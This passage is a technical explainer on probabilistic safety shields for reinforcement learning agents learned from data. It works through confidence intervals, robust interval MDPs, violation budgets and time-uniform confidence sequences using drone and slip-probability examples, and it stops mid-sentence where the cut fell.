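# Bayesian and frequentist confidence for safety shields built on learned models

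## What must a shield know about its environment, and what changes when it has to learn it?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a drone, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. An agent that does not yet know the effect of an action may choose a harmful one, and a penalty for accidents can teach it only after an accident has happened. To reduce this risk, a shield uses a model of the environment to restrict the agent, at each step, to actions that are safe enough according to the model. Early shields ruled out every action that could end badly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the probabilistic shield, which tolerates a small, stated risk.

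A shield's protection depends on its model of the environment. If the designers know the environment's probabilities, they can calculate the risk of each action. If a program instead has to estimate those probabilities while the agent explores, the shield is only as reliable as the stated uncertainty of the estimates.

### Models, specifications and shields

The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses a delivery drone as an example. The states are the cells of a grid, the actions are the four compass directions, and a southwest wind sometimes pushes the drone into a cell it didn't aim for, which may contain a building. The MDP and a policy, which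 is a rule for choosing actions, together determine the probability of a crash.

The safety specification defines what counts as a crash. Engineers usually write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. The simplest specification is "never enter an unsafe state", or G ¬unsafe, where G stands for "always" and ¬ for "not". When outcomes depend on chance, nobody can guarantee that every run will satisfy the formula, so the requirement sets a minimum probability instead. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require the agent to satisfy the formula with probability at least 1 − p. The violation threshold p is the largest acceptable probability of entering an unsafe state.

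To apply the threshold to single actions, a shield needs the lowest violation probability that the agent can still achieve from each state. Call it V(s), and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity when the agent first takes action a:

V(s) = 1 if s is unsafe; otherwise V(s) = the smallest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Q(s, a) = the sum over all next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

A program sets V to zero for every state that is not unsafe, then applies the two equations repeatedly; h repetitions give the risk over the next h steps. The shield allows action a in state s if Q(s, a) ≤ p, which means that some continuation after a keeps the violation probability at or below the threshold. Suppose that flying north has a 4% chance of hitting a building and otherwise leads to a cell from which even the best route has a 2% risk. Then Q = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02, or about 5.9%, so a shield with p = 5% blocks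 the move even though the immediate risk is only 4%.

The number of steps matters because a risk that recurs forever will almost always come true eventually, so designers usually limit how far ahead the shield looks. If they limit it too much, the shield misses later dangers. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task with two roads of 100 steps each, one safe and one that gives more reward but risks slipping into an unsafe state. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road.

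Setting p to zero is possible, but it can slow learning and reduce reward. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the drone faced a 5% chance of being displaced by the wind. It learned faster and earned more reward with shield thresholds of 3% and 5% than with a zero-risk shield or no shield.

Even with a perfect model, the rule has a weakness, because it assesses each step separately and ignores risks the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states, where the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster in each state. With p = 10%, the shield allows the dangerous action every time, because the agent could always play safe afterwards. An agent that takes it four times in a row meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Other designs track the risk across the whole run, but they restrict the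 agent more. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

### When the model comes from data

All of this takes P as given. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that an agent trained under its shield is safe if the designers know the part of the MDP that affects safety (for a drone, this includes the wind and the buildings but not the delivery address). In practice, designers seldom know even this part. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the transition probabilities in reinforcement learning are unknown and have to come from data.

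Estimating transition probabilities by counting outcomes can make a dangerous action look safe, because rare events often don't appear in small samples. If the agent has taken action a in state s a hundred times and landed in s′ three times, the point estimate of P(s, a, s′) is 3%. A program can use such estimates in the equations above as though they were the true probabilities. But an action that ends in disaster one time in ten has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of causing no disasters in ten trials. The point estimate of the danger is then zero, and the shield allows the action under any threshold, as it would after a single trial without a disaster.

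Small errors in estimated risk also add up along a route. If a shield estimates a 0.1% risk at each step of a fifty-step corridor, the total risk is 4.9%, just inside a 5% threshold. If the true risk is 0.5% per step, which is hard to tell apart from 0.1% without thousands of trials, the total is 22%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observed this failure in experiments on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built on point estimates frequently missed the required safety level at small to moderate sample sizes, often while earning high rewards. Shields that guarded against a set of plausible models met the required level. The measurements come from 15 evaluation episodes and three random seeds, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but its direction matches the arithmetic.

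Point estimates can also err towards caution. Brorholt and colleagues tried an estimator that adds imaginary observations to the real ones, so that an untried action with two possible outcomes starts at 50% for each. In one of their tasks, an agent shielded with this estimator almost never left the area around its starting point, plausibly because nearly everything beyond it looked dangerous. In either case, a point estimate doesn't show how much data it is based on, since three slips in a hundred trials and three hundred in ten thousand both give 3%.

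A learned model also depends on the shield, because the shield determines which actions the agent may try and therefore which data it collects. Those data determine the next model and hence the next shield. If the model underestimates a risk, the shield allows the action, the agent takes it, and the resulting slips correct the estimate, though some accidents happen in the process. If the model overestimates a risk, the shield blocks the action and the agent collects no further data on it, so the mistake can last indefinitely.

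Brorholt and colleagues ran a loop of this kind in five simulated environments, recomputing the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes by default. They found that a cautious shield could close off large, harmless parts of an environment because it treats actions with too little data the same way as actions known to be high-risk. To address this, they let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and pick any action at random, which leaves those steps unprotected. When they limited the random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the environments it missed better routes.

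More caution did not reliably produce more safety either. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent first found a mediocre route and used it repeatedly. The extra data made that route look safer than the alternatives, for which the model's estimates were still uncertain, and the shield then kept the agent on that route.

### Chance in the world and doubt about the model

A learned shield has two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The violation threshold p is the highest probability of a safety violation that the designers will accept. Even if they knew the MDP perfectly, the wind would still sometimes blow the drone into a wall. The error budget δ accounts for doubt about the model. It is the probability that the uncertainty statement about the transition probabilities is wrong, so the confidence is 1 − δ.

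The literature calls chance in the world aleatoric uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a car. If a driver presses the accelerator the same way twice, the car will not reach quite the same speed, and no realistic amount of study will remove that variation. If engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, they can reduce that uncertainty by weighing it. A learned MDP involves both kinds, because its transition probabilities are themselves uncertain. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) treats the epistemic uncertainty as an additional layer on top of those probabilities, and this layer shrinks as data come in.

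Both numbers appear in a theorem by Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who compute a shield from a fixed dataset. In the notation used above, it reads:

Pr( Q(s, a) ≤ p in the true MDP ) ≥ 1 − δ, for every action a that the shield allows in state s

The p inside the brackets limits the risk of an accident. The δ outside them limits the chance that the dataset was so unrepresentative that the first limit fails. In most of their experiments, p was 20% and δ was 10%.

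With p = 5%, the designers have accepted an occasional crash, so one does not show that the model is wrong. An error that δ covers may cause no crash for a long time, but it affects every decision based on the same data. If twenty drones share one faulty model, all twenty fly with a risk that nobody has calculated.

A designer must also account for δ when comparing an estimate with p. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is between 10% and 30% according to the data, in an application that tolerates 20%. A shield would block the action if it assumed the worst case and allow it if it assumed the best. Only more data can show whether the true risk, which is a single number, is above or below 20%.

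The notation can also be confusing because δ means different things in different papers. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use δ for the confidence level itself, which is 0.95 in their experiments. In the "δ-shield" that Heck and colleagues discuss, δ governs how much riskier an action may be than the safest option.

### Two ways to express doubt

Statisticians have two main ways of inferring an unknown quantity, such as a transition probability, from data. Explaining them requires five terms.

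A **prior** is a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown quantity, chosen before seeing the data. For instance, a uniform prior on a slip probability spreads its weight evenly between 0 and 1.

A **posterior** is the prior distribution updated on the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each value by the probability of the observed data under that value, then rescales the results so that they total 1.

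A **credible set** is a set of values, or of whole models, that contains at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability. It depends on the prior as well as the data, so two people with different priors can get different credible sets from the same data.

A **confidence set** is computed from data by a procedure whose output contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever that value is. It requires no prior. The true value is fixed, and the probability is over the possible datasets.

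**Coverage** is how often a set or bound contains the true value over repeated data from one fixed environment. A valid confidence set has coverage of at least 1 − δ by definition, whereas the coverage of a credible set depends on the prior and the environment. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, uses "coverage" differently, saying that a set has a coverage guarantee when it contains enough posterior probability, which is the defining property of a credible set.

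### The slip example

A small example is enough to compare the two approaches. In a certain state, one action leads to an unsafe state with unknown probability q. Otherwise it leads to a state with no further danger, so the action's violation probability is q. The threshold p and the error budget δ are both 5%, so the shield allows the action once the 95% upper bound on q is at most 5%. If n independent trials of the action have all avoided the unsafe state, how large must n be for the shield to allow it?

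The shield blocks the action until the bound is low enough, so the trials must come from another source. They might come from a simulator, as in the work of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, from old records, as in that of Galesloot and colleagues, or from the unprotected random steps that Brorholt and colleagues permit. In each case, the evidence amounts to (1 − q)ⁿ, the probability of seeing no slip in n trials. This probability falls as n grows, and it falls faster for large q than for small q, so a long record without slips is evidence against a high risk.

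The upper bound on the probability of a slip stays above zero no matter how many trials pass without one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, even a very large number of trials cannot prove that a transition does not exist. A shield with a threshold of p = 0 would therefore block the action forever, unless its designers knew from another source that a slip was impossible, or that its probability, if not zero, was at least some stated minimum.

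When p is 5%, a finite n is enough, but the set-up does not yet determine how large n must be. That depends on whether the upper bound comes from a confidence set or a posterior, on the prior if it comes from a posterior, and on whether n is fixed in advance or the shield rechecks the bound after every trial.

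## How does a confidence set for transition probabilities become a shield?

A program can build a shield from one fixed batch of data. It counts how often each transition occurred, puts an interval around each transition probability, and combines the intervals into an interval MDP. It then calculates how risky each action would be if every probability took the most harmful value its interval allows, and the shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds p. If the intervals together contain all the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ, the shield's safety claim about the true environment holds with the same confidence.

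### From counts to intervals

Suppose the data contain n trials of action a in state s, and k of them led to state s′. The next state in an MDP depends only on the current state and action, so the trials behave like n tosses of one biased coin, and the point estimate of P(s, a, s′) is k/n. Let τ be the largest acceptable probability that this one interval misses the true value. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, gives the interval

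k/n ± √( ln(2/τ) / (2n) )

The older Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probabilities of coin tosses. Its upper end is the transition probability at which k or fewer successes in n trials would have a probability of only τ/2. Its lower end is the value at which k or more successes would have that probability. Software finds both ends with the beta distribution:

lower end = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, n − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0

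upper end = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, n − k), or 1 if k = n

Here Beta⁻¹(x; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability x. Bayesian statisticians also use this distribution for posteriors, but here it is only a convenient way to calculate coin-toss probabilities and involves no prior.

An interval, unlike a point estimate, reflects the amount of data behind it. With τ = 5%, 3 slips in 100 trials give a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.6% to 8.5%, while 300 slips in 10,000 trials give an interval of about 2.7% to 3.4%. Hoeffding's intervals for the same data are wider, at 0 to 16.6% and 1.6% to 4.4%.

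Some widely used intervals are unsuitable for a shield. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) surveys the options and rejects several, including the standard Wilson score interval, because their coverage can fall below the stated level for some true values. The Wilson interval reaches that level only on average over all possible values, but a shield needs it at the true value in its environment. The paper recommends either the Clopper-Pearson interval or a corrected Wilson interval.

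### One error budget for the whole model

A model with a thousand transitions needs a thousand intervals, and if each has a 5% chance of missing the true probability, some almost certainly will. The usual remedy is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one interval misses is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities. For a model with m unknown transitions, a program therefore sets each interval's error probability τ to δ/m, and all m intervals are then correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound doesn't require the intervals to be independent, which matters because the intervals for the different outcomes of one action come from the same trials.

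Dividing δ in this way adds relatively few trials, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/τ. Designers can also reduce m. If an action has two possible outcomes, one interval determines the other. Some probabilities don't affect safety at all, such as those in parts of the map from which the agent can never reach danger. Meggendorfer and colleagues combined such shortcuts with tighter intervals and matched the standard method's precision on nine test problems with 2 to 134 times fewer samples.

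### How many trials without a slip?

The slip example has a single unknown probability q, and the shield needs only an upper bound on it, so the whole 5% allowed error probability can be assigned to that bound. If q were exactly 5%, n trials without a slip would have probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 5.1% for n = 58 and 4.8% for n = 59. The Clopper-Pearson bound therefore first drops below 5% after 59 trials without a slip, and the shield then allows the action.

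*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) gives the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, under which an average over n trials has probability at most exp(−2ε²n) of being off by ε or more in one direction. If the data contain no slips, the estimated slip probability is zero and its upper bound is ε. Setting both ε and the error probability to 5% gives n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.05²), which rounds up to 600 trials.

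The same formulas give the number of slip-free trials for a stricter threshold and for a larger model:

| | p = 5%, one unknown probability | p = 1%, one unknown probability | p = 5%, δ divided over 1,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 59 | 299 | 194 |
| Hoeffding | 600 | 14,979 | 1,981 |

Both bounds are valid for the same data. Hoeffding's needs more trials because it applies to any independent quantities between 0 and 1, however widely they vary. Its margin must be wide enough for a fair coin, whose results vary as much as possible, and it stays that wide even when the data are all zeros. Clopper-Pearson's margin is narrower for rare events because their results hardly vary. With no slips, its upper bound is roughly 3/n, while Hoeffding's is about 1.2/√n. Making the threshold five times stricter therefore requires about five times as many trials with Clopper-Pearson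 and 25 times as many with Hoeffding.

The choice between Hoeffding's inequality and Clopper-Pearson matters much less for probabilities near one half. When Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated the samples needed to estimate every transition in a set of benchmark models, assuming the least favourable estimates, Hoeffding's inequality required only 1.28 times as many as Clopper-Pearson on average. Shields mostly deal with rare accidents, where the difference is largest. Even so, Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and noted that tighter intervals may be possible, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used Clopper-Pearson.

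### The worst case within the intervals

The interval MDP stands for every MDP whose transition probabilities lie inside the intervals, and these models form the shield's ambiguity set. To find the worst of them, a program uses robust value iteration. The equation for V(s) is the same as for a known MDP, and the one for Q(s, a) gains a maximisation:

Q(s, a) = the largest possible sum over all next states s′ of μ(s′) · V(s′), where μ may be any probability distribution that fits inside the intervals for s and a

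Suilen and colleagues describe this as a game in which the agent picks an action and then an imaginary opponent, called nature in the literature, picks the probabilities that are worst for the agent.

Suppose a drone flying north can end up in one of three places. For each place, the table gives the violation probability V, which the program has already calculated, and the estimate and interval for the probability of getting there.

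| Next state | V | Point estimate | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Gusty cell | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Calm cell | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.78 |

The program first gives each outcome its lowest possible probability. These add up to 0.89, so it has 0.11 left to distribute, starting with the most dangerous outcome. It adds 0.03 to the building, which brings it to its upper limit, and the remaining 0.08 to the gusty cell. The calm cell stays at its minimum. The worst-case risk is 0.04 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.78 × 0.01, or about 6.6%, compared with 4.3% under the point estimates. A shield with p = 5% would therefore allow the move if it used the point estimates, but block it if it used the worst case in the confidence set.

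The program repeats this step for every state and action until the values settle. If V starts at zero, the values approach the true worst case from below, so a program that stops early understates the risk. To avoid this, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept only values that repeating the step would not increase. These values are at least as high as the exact worst-case risk.

An interval MDP is a rectangular set, meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. This can make the result too pessimistic. If a wind has the same strength across the whole map, the calculation may still assume that it is strong in cells where it does harm and weak in cells where it would help. The true model is still in the set, so the error is toward caution. Rectangularity also keeps the calculation manageable, since finding the best policy against a non-rectangular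 set is NP-hard in general. Designers who know that several transitions have the same probability can narrow the intervals by pooling the counts for those transitions, as Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) do in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*.

### Why the confidence carries over to safety

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true transition probability, so the true MDP is one of the models in the confidence set. A policy's worst-case violation probability is its highest violation probability in any of these models, so it is at least as high as the policy's violation probability in the true MDP. If the shield allows only policies whose worst-case violation probability is at most p, every allowed policy also has a violation probability of at most p in the true MDP. This guarantee can fail only if some interval does not contain the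 true probability, which happens with probability at most δ.

The argument covers every policy at once, so the agent can train under the shield for any length of time and settle on a policy nobody had considered when the data were collected, without using more of the error budget. The calculation also works for intervals from other sources, such as credible sets, but then the first step needs a different justification.

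A shield may still be safe when an interval misses the true probability, because the transition may be harmless or caution elsewhere may compensate for the error. Clopper-Pearson intervals often have coverage above their nominal level, and the union bound and worst-case calculation add further caution. The actual failure probability may therefore be far below δ, but this caution can reduce reward.

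With enough data, the guaranteed probability of success can come close to the true one. Schnitzer and colleagues tested fixed policies in simulated environments whose true probabilities they could check. In a drone task with 4,096 states, they used up to a million simulated flights in each sampled set of weather conditions. For the least favourable conditions in the sample, their method guaranteed at least a 71.0% probability that the drone would reach its target without a collision. The true probability was 71.1%.

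With little data, the intervals may be so wide that no action meets the threshold. Galesloot and colleagues then allow the action that comes closest and any others that are nearly as good. This keeps the agent moving, but their theorem assumes that some action always meets the threshold, so it does not cover these states. On Frozen Lake, a task in which the agent crosses a grid with holes, small datasets led to shielded policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

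### Transitions that never appear in the data

The argument also requires the set to include transitions that exist but haven't occurred yet. As in the slip example, no finite sample can rule out such a transition.

This is a serious problem for a shield that has no information about the layout of its environment. One of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' test environments is a grid of 225 cells with five actions. If any cell might follow any other, the error budget has to be split across 253,125 possible transitions. With δ = 5%, a cell that has never followed an action in 1,000 trials still gets an upper bound of 1.6% on its probability. If that cell contains a bomb, the worst-case calculation gives each move a 1.6% chance of landing the agent there, even from the other side of the grid. Over 50 steps, the risk reaches 55%.

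Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, consider two ways to supply the missing knowledge. In the first, the designers know the transition graph, which shows which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. The program sets the probability of every impossible transition to zero and estimates the rest. Galesloot and colleagues also assume a known graph, as does *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. The assumption fits a drone that can only reach neighbouring cells. An action with no data remains risky, since the confidence set still allows a probability of almost 1 for the worst of its possible next states.

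In the second, the designers know a minimum probability, p_min, that every existing transition must have. Once the lower ends of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome. In the grid, with p_min = 5%, this takes 315 trials of an action that always has the same result. In the slip example, if the designers know that a slip is either impossible or at least 10% likely, 29 trials without one are enough to rule it out with 95% confidence. Even a shield with p = 0 could then allow the action.

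Neither assumption comes from the data, and δ doesn't cover the possibility that either is wrong. If the designers leave a real transition out of the graph, the true MDP is outside the set, and collecting more data won't change that.

### A violation budget for the whole run

If a shield checks each action separately, the containment argument shows only that every allowed action leaves the agent a safe way to continue. The agent can still take one acceptable risk after another, as in the earlier chain of four states. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this problem with a violation budget, which tracks how much risk the agent may still take.

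The budget starts at p. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mix of actions, and assigns a new budget to every possible next state. Each state's budget must be at least its worst-case risk under the safest policy, which is 1 for an unsafe state. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the worst-case transition probabilities in the set, must not exceed the current budget. These rules keep the total probability of a violation at or below p.

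In the four-state chain with p = 10%, the dangerous action leads to disaster with probability 10%. Taking it uses 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, the entire risk budget, so the agent can take it once and must then choose the harmless action every time. If the 10% is only an estimate, with an interval from 6% to 15%, the worst-case probability of disaster is 15%. This exceeds the budget, so the agent can't choose the dangerous action with certainty. It can still choose it with probability two thirds, because two thirds of 15% is 10%.

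Every policy that follows these rules is provably safe in every model in the set, and therefore in the true MDP if the set contains it. If the program has calculated the worst-case risks exactly, the shield also provably allows every policy that is safe in every model in the set, under some conditions on how the model simplifies the environment. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy in every environment. The two results are probably compatible because here the agent also declares how it will divide its future risk, which a shield can't infer from single actions.

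A further theorem compares the best shielded policy with the best safe policy in the true MDP. If total reward never exceeds B in size and the worst-case risks are exact, the loss is at most

2B · ηH / (κ + ηH)

where η is the largest distance between the true outcome probabilities of an action and any that the set allows, H is a limit on the expected number of steps until the safety question is settled, and κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety requirement even in the worst case. As data accumulate, η shrinks towards zero and so does the loss. For realistic amounts of data, the formula may say little. The general-purpose value that the authors offer for H is N / p_min^N, where N is the number of states, including the states of the automaton that tracks the specification. With only ten states and a minimum probability of 10%, that is already a hundred billion steps. A second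 bound, for rewards that count less the later they arrive, does not use H.

### The simulated tests

The experiments mentioned earlier used two versions each of a video-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game Pacman. They tested the shield built on point estimates, one built on the true MDP, and two forms of the robust shield, one with a known transition graph and one with a known minimum probability.

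Unlike the point-estimate shields, both robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could construct them. In a version of Pacman where moves sometimes go wrong, the smallest samples left the intervals too wide for any robust shield to exist. With somewhat more data, the robust shields were much safer than required, and the agent earned less reward. With the largest samples, they came close to the shield built from the true MDP, despite a simplification in the software. It spreads the spare budget evenly over the possible next states, which restricts the agent more than the theory requires.

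These results are better evidence against point estimates than for the exact guarantee. Four of the six tasks required safety in only 50% of runs, and the other two required 95% and 99%. Even if all 45 evaluation episodes from the three seeds had no violations, the calculation from the slip example would show only that the risk is below 6.4%, with 95% confidence. Three seeds are also far too few to check whether the intervals contain the true model in 95% of datasets.

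All the samples came from a simulator before the agent started learning. The simulator could try every action in every state as often as necessary, including dangerous actions, without causing harm. The safety model for Pacman leaves out the coins, which reduces it to 4,624 states, but 20,000 samples per state still come to more than 92 million for each action. The guarantee covers the agent's training and later use, provided that the simulator has the same transition probabilities as the real environment. An agent that has to gather its data in the real environment needs a shield from the start and must update it as data arrives. Intervals designed for a fixed sample size lose their stated confidence when they are updated repeatedly. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses this problem.

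## How can a confidence bound stay valid while the shield keeps being updated?

The intervals described so far carry a guarantee for a sample size fixed in advance, but a learning run has no such fixed size. The shield checks each interval repeatedly, and by the time of any check, both luck and the earlier shields have influenced how often the agent has tried each action.

A **confidence sequence** stays valid under these conditions. It is a sequence of confidence sets, one for each sample size, such that with probability at least 1 − δ they all contain the true value, whatever that value is. The idea dates back at least to 1967 work by the statisticians Darling and Robbins. It requires extra trials, and the slip example shows how many.

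### What repeated checks do to an ordinary interval

With one check at a preset sample size, 59 trials without a slip were enough to allow the action. Suppose instead that the shield recalculates its 95% Clopper-Pearson bound after every trial, and that the true slip probability is just above 5%, so it should block the action. It will wrongly allow the action if there are no slips in the first 59 trials, at most one in the first 93, at most two in the first 124, at most three in the first 153 or at most four in the first 181. Each of these events has a probability of just under 5%, but the probability that at least one of them happens is 11.7%, and it keeps rising as trials continue.

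*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in online experiments, where companies monitor results as they arrive but analyse them with methods meant for a fixed sample size.

By the law of the iterated logarithm, over an endless series of trials, the gap between the observed frequency and the true probability keeps returning to about √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the gap after n trials. An ordinary 95% interval reaches only about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Since √(2 ln ln n) grows without limit, the interval will, with probability 1, exclude the true value again and again. A stricter level, such as 99.9%, only delays the first exclusion.

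However, the factor √(2 ln ln n) grows very slowly, from 2.1 after 10,000 trials to 2.5 after ten billion. The practical effect of repeated checking therefore depends on how tight the original interval is. For an event with a probability of 5%, Hoeffding's 95% interval extends 6.2 standard errors in each direction, and the factor reaches 6.2 only when n has more than 100 million digits. The looseness that made Hoeffding's inequality require 600 trials where Clopper-Pearson required 59 also offsets most of the effect of repeated checks. A designer who switches to the tighter interval to save trials loses this protection.

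### Counts that depend on the outcomes

One remedy is to fix the number of updates in advance. If the shield will update ten times, each update can be given a tenth of δ, and the union bound keeps the total error probability at or below δ. In the slip example, this raises the requirement from 59 trials to 104, because 0.95¹⁰⁴ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.5%.

This works if the number of trials at each update is also fixed. In a learning run, the designers can schedule the updates, say every 1,000 episodes, but they can't schedule how often the agent will have tried a given action by then, because that depends on what happened when the agent tried it before.

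Suppose a test program spends its trials on actions the shield hasn't yet cleared, testing each one until its 95% bound falls below the threshold. Even if the shield checks the results only once, after at most 181 trials, it will wrongly clear the action with probability 11.7%, because the program stopped when the data favored clearance. Giving each of ten updates a level of 0.5% doesn't fix this, since the program can still choose when to stop. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a program with unlimited time before the update would eventually reach a false clearance at any fixed level.

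Learning agents do something similar by accident. For example, an agent might stop taking an action after its first slip. If the slip probability is 5%, the observed frequency at that moment (one slip divided by the number of trials) averages 15.8%, about three times the true risk. A shield that treats this frequency as an ordinary estimate will probably block the action, and the mistake may then persist.

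Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, trace the problem to the order of two phrases. An ordinary bound holds "for every n, with probability at least 1 − δ", so it can fail on different datasets for different n, and choosing n based on the data can raise the probability of failure above δ. A confidence sequence holds "with probability at least 1 − δ, for every n". The probability that it fails for even one n is therefore at most δ, so the guarantee holds however n is chosen.

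### A list written in advance

The first repair uses only the tools of the previous section and a thought experiment. Suppose that before the run begins, the environment draws an endless list of next states for each state s and action a, with each entry drawn independently from the true probabilities P(s, a, ·). The first time the agent takes a in s, it moves to the first state on the list, the second time to the second, and so on. Since the next state in an MDP depends only on the current state and action, runs produced this way have the same probabilities as real ones.

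The agent and the shield determine how far down each list the run gets, and when, but not what the list contains. For each n, the interval calculated from the first n entries is therefore an ordinary interval for a fixed sample size. If the interval for n has error probability τₙ, and the τₙ sum to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every interval along the list is correct, including the one the agent has reached at an update.

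A common choice is τₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. In the slip example, the shield then allows the action once

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05 × 6 / (π²n²)

At n = 290, the left side is 3.47 × 10⁻⁷ and the right side is 3.61 × 10⁻⁷, so 290 trials without a slip are enough, but 289 are just too few. That is almost five times the 59 trials needed for a single preset check.

The argument depends on the environment being an MDP with fixed probabilities. If the recorded state leaves out the weather, and the agent tends to fly north on calm days, its trials of flying north are not draws from one list. The program must also count every trial, because discarding some based on their outcomes would change the list.

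Most of the 290 trials are needed because the union bound is crude. It adds the error probabilities for 200 trials and for 201 trials as though the two errors never occurred together, although the datasets are nearly identical and a bound that fails on one usually fails on the other. Chugg and colleagues dismiss naive union bounds over all sample sizes as too loose in both theory and practice.

### Ville's inequality

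A better fix considers the whole run at once. It uses a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, which is easiest to understand in terms of gambling.

A gambler starts with one unit of money, never borrows, and plays a game whose odds are fair or worse. Let Mₙ be the gambler's wealth after n rounds. Whatever has happened so far, the expected wealth after the next round is at most the current wealth. A process with this property is a supermartingale, or a martingale if the odds are exactly fair. Ville's inequality limits the probability that the gambler will ever become rich:

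Pr( Mₙ ≥ 1/δ for some n ) ≤ δ

With δ = 5%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 units, even in a game without end.

*SCARCE* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the gambler quits when their wealth reaches 1/δ, or after round N if it hasn't reached 1/δ by then. Quitting early can't turn a fair game into a favourable one, so the expected wealth at the end is still at most 1. Let r be the probability of reaching 1/δ by round N. The gambler leaves with at least 1/δ in those cases and never with less than 0, so the expected wealth is at least r/δ. Since it is also at most 1, r ≤ δ. This holds for every N, so the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is also at most δ.

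Markov's inequality gives the same limit δ, but only for the gambler's wealth after one preset round. Ville's inequality extends the limit to all rounds without loosening it, provided that the wealth comes from a single game. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) warns against applying Ville's inequality to a collection of quantities that are each valid only at their own time. Hoeffding's intervals for different sample sizes are such a collection. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) show in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that Hoeffding's interval corresponds to a game in which the size of the bets depends on the planned sample size n. A different n would require different bets from the first round on, so the intervals for different sample sizes belong to different games, and Ville's inequality doesn't cover them together.

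### From wealth to a confidence sequence

To build a confidence set, a program plays a separate game for each candidate value q of the slip probability, betting against that value. If q is the true value, the game is fair, and the probability that the program's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. If q is wrong, a good strategy makes money. The confidence set after n trials consists of all candidates against which the program currently holds less than 1/δ, so the probability that the set ever excludes the true value is at most δ.

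One way to bet against q is to back a rival value θ. After each trial, the program multiplies its wealth by the probability of the outcome under θ divided by its probability under q. This factor is θ/q after a slip and (1 − θ)/(1 − q) otherwise. If q is true, the expected factor is

q × θ/q + (1 − q) × (1 − θ)/(1 − q) = θ + 1 − θ = 1

so the game is fair. After n trials, the wealth is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two values explain the data.

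A single rival does well only if it lies near the truth. The method of mixtures therefore spreads the initial unit of money over many rivals and adds up what they earn. A sum of fair games is still a fair game. If the program spreads the money evenly over all θ between 0 and 1, the wealth after k slips in n trials has a simple formula:

Mₙ(q) = 1 / ( (n + 1) × the probability of exactly k slips in n trials under q )

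The confidence set therefore contains every q under which the observed number of slips has a probability greater than δ/(n + 1). Without any slips, the shield can rule out q = 5% and everything above it once

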